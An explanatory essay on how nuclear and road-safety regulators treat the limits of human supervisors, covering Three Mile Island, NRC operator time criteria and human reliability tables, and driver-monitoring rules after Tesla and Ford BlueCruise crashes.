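At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Rising pressure opened a relief valve, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should soon have closed again, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

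A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve's control was receiving the electrical signal that held it open. When the light went out, the operators took this to mean that the valve was shut. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water, but the operators sharply reduced the flow. An instrument showed that the pressuriser, a tank that controls pressure in the cooling system, was filling up, and they had been trained not to let it fill completely. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor, where steam was forming and pushing water into the pressuriser. About half of the reactor core melted.

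President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported that October. The commission found that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. But it traced their mistakes to poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. It criticised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the industry for concentrating on equipment safety and neglecting the people who ran the equipment.

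The NRC had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important, according to GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review by Congress's auditors. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor, which was at low power, suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

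### What changed after the accident

The NRC made every plant review its control room for design faults and install a display that brings the most important safety readings together. It also required an engineer on each shift to advise the operators. *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000), from a panel of outside experts called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), lists further changes, including minimum staffing levels, tougher operator licensing, and training on simulators that match the operators' own plant.

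Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms, so that operators could respond to falling pressure, for example, before they knew its cause. The older procedures had required them to identify the accident first. The change did more than extra training could, because it removed some of the diagnosis that operators had failed at during the Three Mile Island accident.

### How long a plant must manage without its operators

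Before the accident, engineers had already begun making assumptions about operators' response times. Under their "ten-minute rule", a plant's safety could not depend on anything its operators did in the first ten minutes of an accident. *Safety Related Operator Action*, a study by Bott and Haas for the NRC, found that the rule had no written basis and that designers often used other times.

In 1973 a group at the American Nuclear Society (ANS) began turning the rule into a standard, later published as ANSI/ANS-58.8. The NRC's predecessor voted against the first draft because it wanted more automation, and suggested margins of up to an hour. A 1976 draft allowed operators at least 10 minutes in the mildest and most frequent of three classes of event, and at least 20 in the other two. The group accepted that it had no data to justify these figures, but it wanted designers and regulators to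 stop arguing about each plant separately.

The designer works backwards from the moment the plant would exceed a safety limit. Suppose operators have to start a standby pump, and the cooling water will get too hot 28 minutes after a fault.

1. The pump takes three minutes to have an effect, so the operators must finish by minute 25.
2. Starting it takes four separate manipulations. The draft allowed at least 45 seconds for each, or three minutes in all, so the operators must begin by minute 22.
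3. The first alarm comes at minute 2, which leaves 20 minutes for the operators to get over the initial stress, work out what has happened and plan what to do.

Twenty minutes would just satisfy the draft, even for the most serious events. With 19 minutes, the designer would have had to automate the pump or alter the plant to gain time. The 1984 standard also allowed a manual action only if a single mistake in one manipulation would not take the plant past its design limits. This added condition closely resembles how engineers treat machines.

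To test whether the draft's times were realistic, Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, ran ten simulated emergencies with 24 groups of operators from three electricity companies. The groups generally responded within those times. But they were not consistently slower in more severe events, even though the draft allowed more time for events because they were more severe. They also left out required steps more than 5 per cent of the time, though the data were limited. Earlier interviews had suggested that operators often act on symptoms before they finish diagnosing the problem, whereas the draft assumed that they diagnose first.

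The time margins also failed to account for the harm operators can cause by taking the wrong action, as the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed. They covered only how long operators need to take the right one. At Three Mile Island, the emergency water pumps had already started, and the operators reduced the flow within about five minutes of the fault, so more time to start a pump would not have helped.

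### A requirement that the NRC never adopted

The NRC had been considering a time criterion of its own since 1978. According to NRC's *Item B-17*, its staff estimated the value of automating more actions by assuming that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early part of an accident and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. They estimated that the change would cost $72 million across 143 plants and spare the public 7,800 person-rem (the sum of radiation doses across a population), or about $9,200 per person-rem. The staff gave the issue medium priority.

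In 1995 the NRC staff proposed to settle the issue by endorsing the ANS standard. The ACRS advised against this because the standard's technical basis was not available for review. In 2000 the NRC closed the issue without adding a requirement, saying that better training, the new procedures and other changes since 1979 had dealt with it. The ACRS agreed, and also accepted that more automation would not be worth the cost.

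Like the FAA, the NRC has sometimes responded to a human limit with training. But the NRC was better placed to do this than the FAA was with see-and-avoid, because automatic systems already did most of the urgent work in nuclear plants. Bott and Haas looked for accidents in which the safety case required an operator to act and found very few.

The NRC has been stricter with companies that want to replace an automatic action with a manual one. In *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), it warned that more companies were doing this, often without enough thought about human performance. At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, operators had to switch the emergency cooling to another source of water before a storage tank ran low. The company changed the procedure in 1996 and assumed operators would have 11.3 minutes after a small leak. NRC inspectors found too little evidence that this was enough in the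 worst case, in which a valve failed to close automatically. The company couldn't reproduce that failure in its simulator, and it left plausible operator mistakes out of its analysis. Boeing's test of pilots' reactions for the 737 MAX had a similar flaw, but at Salem the regulator found it before an accident.

### Showing that every crew is fast enough

The NRC's review plan for human factors (2016) sets out a fairly detailed four-stage process for companies that want credit for a manual action, meaning permission to count on the action in their safety analysis.

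1. Analysts compare the time available before the plant exceeds a limit with the time that operators require, including a margin for what the estimate may have missed.
2. A separate team of operators, technical experts and human factors specialists checks the estimate. If the gap between the two times is small, such as less than 30 minutes, the team uses at least two methods.
3. Crews carry out the action in real time on a simulator that matches the plant. Their average time must not exceed the estimate. Each crew's own time, plus the margin, must be less than the time available.
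4. The company keeps checking that its operators can still do it.

Suppose that 40 minutes are available and the required margin is 10. A crew that takes 32 minutes fails because it has only eight minutes to spare. An average would hide that crew, just as a mean takeover time hides the slowest drivers. At an existing plant, all crews take part, so the company can't pick its best.

If the crews fail, the company has to change its design strategy, and if no manual approach works, it "should" consider automation. The word "should" leaves some room, and the plan is guidance for the NRC's reviewers rather than law, but the plan still comes very close to making the operators' speed a design constraint.

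The test measures speed better than attention. In the ANS draft, timing starts with an alarm, which many people who oversee AI won't have. A crew in a simulator is also busy and expects something to go wrong. The same review plan warns that operators of highly automated plants may have too little to do and so miss things, but the timed exercise would not reveal this.

Some other NRC guidance does address attention through design. *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2008) covers computers that can carry out the steps of a procedure. The computer should stop at predefined points, such as before a step that calls for significant judgement, so that operators can follow what it is doing. It should also start a control action only when an operator commands it. Operators could still develop approval fatigue, but the stops come at chosen points instead of at every step.

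### From minutes to probabilities

A time test gives a pass or a fail. Engineers who estimate how often a plant will have a serious accident need probabilities, because they multiply the chances that pumps, valves and people will fail along each chain of events. For people, these probabilities come from human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely a person is to fail at a defined task in defined conditions.

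Swain and Guttmann (1980) wrote the standard reference, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, for the NRC and completed it in 1983. The final edition includes a table of the probability that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed a problem by a certain time. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, explained how to apply the handbook within a study of a whole plant.

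| Minutes since the first clear signal | Probability that the crew has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 0.0001 |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 0.00001 |

These values apply to a single abnormal event. An analyst can raise or lower them, for instance if the crew has never practised for the event, and must allow more time if a second event follows closely.

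The operators with the standby pump had 20 minutes for diagnosis, so the table gives them a failure probability of 0.01. Suppose that the fault occurs once in 1,000 years of reactor operation. The chance in any one year that it occurs and the crew fails to diagnose it in time is:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

That is once in 100,000 reactor-years. It would be once in 10,000 if the crew had only 10 minutes, and once in a million if they had 30. Automating the pump, at the failure rate that the NRC's staff assumed in 1982, would make it once in 10 million. A full analysis would also include the chance that the crew diagnoses the fault correctly but then makes a slip with the controls. When there is plenty of time, slips can add more to the risk than misdiagnosis does.

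The designer can now compare a slower leak, a better alarm and an automatic pump in the same units. The calculation includes an overseer's limits in the same way as a valve's, and see-and-avoid has no such calculation.

### How far to trust the numbers

Swain and Guttmann had few records of real emergencies, so they based the diagnosis table largely on expert judgement and gave its values wide margins of uncertainty. The value for 20 minutes is 0.01, with a range from 0.001 to 0.1. Across that range, the accident in the example could happen anywhere from once in 10,000 reactor-years to once in a million. Either end of the range changes the estimate as much as giving the crew ten minutes less or more would.

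Estimates also depend on who makes them. In a European exercise in the 1980s, the organisers needed three rounds before different teams were analysing the same tasks in enough detail to compare their results. A later American study had several teams apply the same method, and their diaries showed that they differed considerably even in how long they spent on the analysis.

The largest test of the methods was the International HRA Empirical Study, which NRC staff helped to run. It compared 13 analyst teams' predictions with how 14 crews performed in a simulator at Halden in Norway. The study examined 15 possible failures in two kinds of accident, a burst tube in a steam generator and a loss of feedwater. In the simple version of the burst tube, one of the 14 crews failed to isolate the damaged steam generator in time. In a more complex version, where other faults hid the usual signs, seven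 failed, although the time limits were similar. A table based only on time could not have predicted that difference, and analysts can adjust for a confusing situation only if they notice what makes it confusing.

The study, done about three decades after the Three Mile Island accident, also included a misleading fault much like the one there. A relief valve stayed partly open while its indicator showed that it was closed. All seven crews that faced this fault failed to shut the backup valve in the time allowed.

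Fourteen crews are too few to confirm a good estimate, though they can expose a very bad one. If all 14 succeed at a task, the true failure probability could still be as high as 19 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). Showing that it is below 1 per cent at the same confidence would require about 300 crews, all of them succeeding. Analysts will probably always need some judgement to estimate the small probabilities that matter most in a nuclear plant. A newer NRC method draws more on cognitive psychology and gives analysts a more structured way to break down the task, but it still takes its error probabilities from a panel of experts.

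A precise figure can also make a weak calculation look strong. The NRC's 1982 estimate for automating operators' actions came to 7,800 person-rem, but the staff acknowledged that a better analysis could change the balance of benefit and cost by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. The staff took the early risk they attributed to operators' errors and multiplied it by 10 per cent, because operators take only 10 per cent of the early actions. This step looks doubtful, because if all those errors occur in the actions that operators take, it counts the 10 per cent twice and makes the early benefit of automation ten times too small. The step makes more sense if many of the errors come from operators interfering with automatic systems, as at Three Mile Island.

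But the staff wrote down their assumptions, so others can find and dispute a doubtful step, which they can't do with an instruction to be vigilant. The numbers are most useful for comparing designs and showing where time is short. They are much less reliable as a prediction that a crew will fail only once in 1,000 attempts.

### Walls or people

Fire protection gave the NRC a direct choice between relying on a physical barrier and relying on a person. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cable insulation. The fire disabled many of the safety systems. The NRC responded in 1980 with a rule for plants that had started operating before 1979. If the cables for a safety system and for its backup run through the same area, the plant has to protect one set in one of three ways:

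- a barrier that can withstand fire for three hours;
- at least 20 feet (about six metres) between the two sets with nothing combustible in between, plus fire detectors and automatic suppression such as sprinklers;
- a barrier that can withstand fire for one hour, plus detectors and automatic suppression.

Many plants relied on operators instead. If a fire destroyed the cables to a valve, for example, someone would go to the valve and turn it by hand. The NRC came to think this was a reasonable alternative in most cases. Its *Fire Protection Program* (2005) proposed accepting such manual actions as a fourth option if they met set criteria and the area had detectors and automatic fire suppression.

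The industry opposed the proposal even though it would have legalised what plants were doing. Several companies argued that the NRC's guidance already allowed manual actions, so the proposal would impose new conditions on existing plants. They also expected it to lead to many exemption requests (NRC, 2006). For example, a plant without sprinklers in the right place would not have met the conditions, however quick its operators were. The NRC's staff concluded that the rule would not save anyone much work. The commissioners agreed to drop it in February 2006 (Vietti-Cook, 2006, *Staff Requirements*), and the NRC formally withdrew it in March.

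That left the 1980 rule in force, and the NRC (2006) reminded companies that the rule did not list manual actions as a way to comply. A plant that still wanted to use them in place of a barrier needed an exemption, or could move to a different set of fire rules based on estimates of risk. In 2007 the NRC published NUREG-1852, a report with criteria for judging these actions. Operators must be able to complete the action in the time available, and do so dependably. According to the NRC's draft of the report, the company has to show this with timed demonstrations in which operators carry out as much of the action as possible. Under the NRC's review plan, tests of work outside the control room should also account for the walk to the equipment, poor lighting and harsh conditions.

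The fire dispute complicates the claim that regulators discount human limits. The strict rule gave operators no credit, and companies wanted the regulator to rely on people more. The proposed rule, which did not pass, would have let people replace part of a wall if they met its numerical criteria. A time criterion can therefore weaken protection as well as strengthen it, depending on what it replaces. Timed demonstrations are much better evidence than a company's assurance that its staff are well trained, but companies can't fill a plant with real smoke to run them.

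### Reactors that don't need their operators

In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, a set of rules for advanced reactors (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). Companies can use it instead of the older licensing rules. It creates a category of "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", plants that can meet the safety criteria without relying on any human action to control an accident. According to a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*, these plants can use operators who hold a general licence, whereas older plants need operators individually licensed by the NRC.

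For other plants, Part 53 lets companies propose their own operator staffing levels if an analysis supports them, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026). The NRC plans to focus its human factors reviews on the actions that matter most for safety, according to draft guidance in its *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*.

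For the self-reliant plants, the NRC has in effect moved to the top of the hierarchy of controls, because the safety case no longer includes any task that operators could perform too slowly. The NRC relaxes the requirements for operators only after the designer has shown that the plant can stay safe without them. The designer also has to consider what operators might switch off, because they could still do harm by intervening when they shouldn't, as they did when they cut back the emergency water at Three Mile Island.

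## Why have rules for partly automated cars kept relying on an attentive driver?

American carmakers can sell a car that steers itself under its driver's supervision without first showing that drivers do supervise it. They face no test like the one the NRC sets for self-reliant reactors. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a summary of the board's work on automated vehicles, notes that there are no performance standards for these systems or for the equipment that checks whether the driver is paying attention.

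### What each level asks of the driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, uses the same levels. In partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed while the driver constantly watches the road for hazards and takes over when the automation fails. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways, but they must still watch the road.

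In conditional automation (Level 3), the car drives itself in set conditions, such as motorway traffic, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. A Level 3 driver therefore responds to a signal, as a control-room crew responds to an alarm. A Level 2 driver may get no signal, because the system can't warn of a hazard it hasn't detected. Like Mackworth's volunteers, the Level 2 driver must watch for something that rarely happens.

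### What the NTSB asked for

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing its path, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the probable causes as the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had permitted this overreliance, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation* (2017). Autopilot used the force of the driver's hands on the wheel to measure engagement. During the 37 minutes it was on, it detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

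In 2017 the NTSB asked carmakers to find a better way to monitor drivers and to add safeguards that stop people from using the systems in conditions they were not designed for. It asked NHTSA to verify those safeguards and to have cars record what their automation was doing before a crash. In March 2018, another Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a crash barrier. The driver, who had probably been distracted by a game on his phone, died. In 2020 the NTSB therefore asked NHTSA to develop a standard for driver monitoring systems, which infer from gaze, head position or steering whether a driver is attentive, and then to require these systems in all new Level 2 cars.

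The NTSB rates the responses it receives. The ratings below come from its 2026 report on two BlueCruise crashes, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*.

| What the NTSB asked for | Whom it asked | How it rated the response |
|---|---|---|
| Define, record and report data on automation in crashes (2017) | Transportation Department and NHTSA | Unacceptable in 2020, closed as unacceptable in 2026 |
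| Monitor drivers' engagement more effectively (2017) | Six carmakers | Acceptable for five, unacceptable for one |
| Develop a standard for driver monitoring, then require it (2020) | NHTSA | Acceptable in 2021, closed as acceptable in 2026 |
| Work with NHTSA on that standard (2020) | SAE International | Closed as unacceptable in 2026, with no response received |
| Require cars to record data on partial automation (2026) | NHTSA | Unacceptable from the day of issue |
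| Require effective driver monitoring (2026) | NHTSA | Awaiting a response |

The NTSB closed those two recommendations as "acceptable" because NHTSA was doing research, not because it had done what the board wanted, and replaced them with a new one. In 2026 the United States still had no standard for driver monitoring. SAE International had shown little interest in helping, but NHTSA told the board that it had enough expertise to write a standard by itself.

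### Why NHTSA said no

NHTSA (2020) explained in a June letter to the NTSB why it would not develop a method of verifying that Level 2 systems operate only in the conditions they were designed for, such as certain speeds, road types, weather, light and traffic. Carmakers' systems differ widely, and software updates change them after sale. US law requires vehicle standards to be objective and practicable, because manufacturers certify their own cars against them. NHTSA doubted that any single test could meet those requirements and also cover every system on the market. For example, if a car allows automation only on mapped roads, testers couldn't use a test track to check how it behaves in other difficult conditions.

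NHTSA left open whether to set a standard for driver monitoring. It promised more research and said it would consider action afterwards. It also declined, "at this time", to open a defect investigation into Autopilot. Throughout the letter, it emphasised that Level 2 is driver assistance, which depends on a driver who is "fully and continuously engaged".

The legal difficulty is serious for a test that must cover every driving condition. It is a weaker reason for having no standard on driver monitoring, since a laboratory can measure how long a driver looks away before a warning sounds. The argument from the definition of Level 2 is weaker still, because a definition of what the driver must do for the system to be safe is not evidence that drivers do it. NHTSA acknowledged in the same letter that distraction was a known safety problem and might be a factor with these systems too. Boeing's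 assumption about pilots on the 737 MAX was similarly unproven.

NHTSA later used its power over defects, which it had cited in the letter as an alternative to new rules. In 2021 it opened an investigation into Autopilot after a series of crashes with parked emergency vehicles. In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all its cars on US roads, to better ensure that drivers pay attention while using Autopilot (Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026)). The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts and additional checks.

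The recall is evidence that regulators sometimes do more about human limits than urge drivers to take care. It treated a weak check on the driver's attention as a fault in the car, which the manufacturer had to change. But it came after years of crashes and applied to only one company. It also set no numerical standard for other carmakers to design to, and in 2024 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the update was good enough.

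### Five seconds in San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at about 75 miles an hour, or 33 metres a second, and neither the car nor its driver braked or steered. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds before the crash. The driver of a car ahead had seen the Honda and changed lanes in time.

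The Ford had a camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's gaze. Its alert system worked as follows.

1. A timer started when the driver looked away from the windscreen.
2. After five seconds of continuous looking away, the car displayed a message, with a chime unless the driver was looking at the instrument panel. In that case the chime came three seconds later.
3. If the driver still didn't look up, the alerts grew more urgent, and eventually the car braked.
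4. If the camera detected the driver looking at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds, the timer went back to zero.

The driver was following directions on the console screen to a charging station. The timer readings below come from the car's record of where he looked in the last five seconds. He may have begun the first glance before the recording started.

| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Alert timer at the end of the glance | Total seconds away from the road |
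|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Console | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0 | 1.4 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Console | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Console | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0 | 4.0 |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five, never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time, and at the console for the rest. The system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. He could have continued like this all the way to Houston without an alert.

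Glances this short would probably miss a rare hazard. The NTSB cites experiments in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. Viewers could often detect a hazard in less than half a second when half the clips contained one, but they missed 57 per cent of hazards when only one clip in 100 did. A driver on a quiet motorway at night similarly has little reason to expect a stationary car.

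Euro NCAP, a European programme that tests and rates new cars, uses a stricter method. To earn its top safety rating, a car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at a time. It must also detect repeated short glances away that add up to 10 seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets that count. If a driver repeated the San Antonio pattern from the start, the Ford's timer would never reach five seconds, but Euro NCAP's count would reach 10 after about 12.4 seconds because no glance at the road lasts long enough to reset it.

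It is less certain that this test would have prevented the crash. The Ford had already warned its driver 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. The NTSB adds those two glances to the last four seconds and concludes that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the final 30 seconds. But most of the first glance must have come before those 30 seconds began, so the records may show only about 10 seconds of looking away within them. That is right at Euro NCAP's threshold, and a two-second look at the road in the unrecorded part would have reset the count.

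Euro NCAP's three-second limit would more clearly have helped, because it would have triggered the second alert at least ten seconds before impact instead of eight. The driver was looking at the console again within three seconds of the alert he did get, so an earlier alert would have given him more time but might not have kept his eyes on the road.

### What the camera and the car missed

Eight days after the San Antonio crash, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia, killing two people. It was travelling at 72 miles an hour in a roadworks zone with a limit of 45. The driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. The monitoring system recorded her as looking towards the windscreen for the five seconds before the crash.

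The NTSB tested how this could happen by having a man sit in a similar Ford and hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When he looked at the phone, the system classified him as looking through the windscreen. Even a strict limit on glances depends on equipment that measures them accurately. Euro NCAP's test includes a phone in this position, so a regulator could require carmakers to deal with it.

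Above 65 miles an hour, the Ford's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, did not slow for vehicles that had been stationary since its sensors first detected them. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking hard for no reason is dangerous. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Ford also told the NTSB that it did not expect current automatic emergency braking to respond to a stationary car in conditions like those of the two crashes.

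Yet BlueCruise could operate at up to 80 miles an hour with the driver's hands off the wheel, and up to 113 with hands on. Ford knew its sensors' limits at motorway speed, but relied on the driver to make up for them instead of limiting the speed. This counts against a simple version of the claim that designs change to account for machine limits but not human ones. The NTSB recommended that the Transportation Department issue guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do.

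Ford did account for some of drivers' limits by allowing hands-free driving only on roads it had mapped and approved, so drivers did not have to judge which roads were suitable. Some other Level 2 systems share the steering with the driver. Research cited by the NTSB found that these systems hold the lane less precisely but keep drivers more engaged. A driver who notices the car wandering slightly has a reason to keep watching. But shared steering works only if drivers keep their hands on the wheel, and hands-free systems are sold as a way to avoid that effort.

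Drivers do not reliably learn from carmakers' instructions how much to trust a system. In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, between 12 and 52 per cent of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving. In another study, drivers using a system that required their hands on the wheel received a first warning every 3.2 miles, on average, for taking them off. The San Antonio driver had owned his car from new, and the NTSB found that he understood how BlueCruise worked, so better instructions would probably not have helped him.

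### Rules that limit looking away

NHTSA had recommended numerical limits on visual distraction long before these crashes. Under its 2013 guidelines for built-in car screens, a driver should be able to complete a task, such as entering an address, with glances away from the road of no more than two seconds each and 12 seconds in total. The guidelines also include tests for carmakers to use. In one, 24 people perform the task, and at least 21 must meet the criteria, which allow a small share of longer glances. If fewer do, the carmaker should make the task unavailable while the car is moving.

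The guidelines come close to a design constraint because they state a human limit, describe how to test for it and recommend changing the machine if people fail the test. They are voluntary, but the NTSB says the industry accepted them as a reference, which suggests that a regulator can influence design without a binding rule.

All three of the San Antonio driver's recorded glances at the console were under two seconds. A limit on single glances does little to ensure that drivers look at the road for long enough in between. Two seconds may also be too long. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, a hazard appeared just after drivers looked back at the road, about 2.5 seconds before they would hit it. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds to respond on average, and none of them crashed. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds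 on average, and some of them crashed. These drivers were steering for themselves, so the result may not apply exactly to people supervising automation.

The European Union has made distraction warnings compulsory in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. At more than 50 kilometres an hour, the car must warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds, for example at a phone in their lap. The requirement applies whether the driver or the automation is steering.

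The EU rule requires carmakers to show that the warning works, which is more than US rules demand. But it doesn't require anyone to show that drivers respond by paying attention, and the car can keep going at the same speed if they don't. The EU therefore still relies on a warning to deal with lapses in attention, though the warning appears only when the driver has looked away.

### Ten seconds to take over

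UN Regulation 157 does more to limit what a car can require of its driver. The EU, Japan and other countries apply it to Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, and an amendment later raised the maximum to 130. The United States certifies cars under its own rules and does not apply the UN regulation.

When the car nears the end of a stretch of road where it can drive itself, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that it could still stop in time if nobody responded. It must make the warning stronger within four seconds of the request and normally keep driving for at least ten, though it may start stopping sooner if there is a severe fault. If the driver does not take over, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. The car must also keep checking that the driver is belted in the seat and available,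 for example by monitoring eye movements or use of the controls.

The regulation gives no derivation for the ten seconds. Research on takeover times suggests that ten seconds is enough for most drivers but not all. Under the illustrative distribution used earlier, about one driver in 370 would need longer. In a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers under no time pressure took about two to 26 seconds to resume control.

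The exact number matters less here than in the certification of the 737 MAX, because the regulation provides for drivers who miss the deadline. If one driver in 370 is late, the car stops instead of continuing uncontrolled. Stopping still carries some danger, since the Honda in San Antonio was also stopped in a motorway lane. But the answer to all three questions is yes for this regulation, unlike for the Level 2 rules. It sets a deadline for the driver, requires the manufacturer to demonstrate the handover and requires the car to act if the driver doesn't.

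Regulation 157 also uses human reaction times to judge the car. Its guidance on vehicles cutting in describes a competent and careful driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The car should avoid any crash that such a driver could avoid. Regulators were willing to set precise figures for an attentive person when they needed a standard for the car.

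### Who is to blame when a supervisor looks away

The most prominent criminal case over a lapse in supervision followed a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving equipment hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and step in if the system failed. The equipment detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but did not correctly identify her or predict her path. Vasquez was looking down for most of that time, and the NTSB found that a television programme streaming on a phone had distracted her.

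Uber had made the job harder by cutting the crew of its test cars from two people to one and by switching off Volvo's automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The NTSB put Vasquez's failure to monitor the road first in its statement of probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risk, weak supervision of its operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency. It recommended that Uber complete a safety management system, and that NHTSA and the states review developers' safety plans before allowing tests on public roads. The NTSB has since closed the recommendation to Uber.

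In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. That decision doesn't show that Uber's arrangements were sound, because a prosecutor has to prove a crime and not just a bad design. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge imposed three years of supervised probation. Vasquez was paid to watch the road and had a phone playing, so it is hard to call the charge baseless. But the prosecution did nothing to make watching a machine for hours easier, and a more conscientious operator would have found it about as hard.

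The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, dealt with the problem before such cars went on sale in Britain. Their 2022 joint report relied on evidence that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to take part in it. They concluded that a car should count as self-driving only if it is safe without a person watching the road, the car or the way it drives. The person in the driving seat, whom they called the user-in-charge, may have to respond to a clear and timely request to take over, but a carmaker may not rely on that person to notice a danger the car has missed.

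Parliament adopted this approach in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. While an authorised car is driving itself, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way it drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and loses the immunity if they do not take control by the end of the handover period. The Act requires this period to be long enough for the user to prepare and take over, but does not set it in seconds. The car must keep driving safely and legally during the period, and must deal safely with a user who fails to respond.

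Because watching passively is difficult, the commissions concluded that if the law allows people to stop watching, it should not punish them for what they failed to see. The maker of an automated system also has a stronger reason to make the car safe by itself if it can't pass responsibility to the person in the seat. However, the immunity covers only cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. The driver of a Level 2 car in Britain is still legally responsible for all of its driving, even though watching passively is just as difficult in that car. The Act makes it an offence to market such a car in a way that could confuse people into thinking it drives itself.

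### Where US rules stood at the end of 2026

In its April 2026 letters, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. The systems would have to warn about short glances that add up over time, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight, and time their alerts to minimise how long drivers look away. The recommendation covers the weaknesses found in the Fords but, unlike Euro NCAP's test, contains no numbers, so NHTSA would have to choose them. NHTSA presented the first results of its research on driver monitoring in November 2025, after Congress ordered work on the subject in a 2021 law.

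NHTSA also lacks the data to show how often inattention leads to a crash. Since 2021 it has required carmakers to report crashes involving Level 2 systems, but carmakers can be slow to learn of them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. In 2017 the NTSB had asked for reports of the miles driven with these systems switched on, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA had planned to propose that cars record more about partial automation before a crash, but dropped the plan in 2025.

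Most of the pressure on Level 2 still comes from investigations of individual systems. NHTSA opened one into BlueCruise after the two Ford crashes. It is also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which requires a driver's full attention despite its name. One inquiry, covering 3.2 million cars, concerns the system's failure to detect poor visibility or warn drivers of it. Another, covering 2.9 million, concerns traffic violations. In September 2026, Claims Journal reported, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Transportation Department what it was doing about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. The videos don't show how common this is, but they suggest that the 2023 recall did not end the problem.

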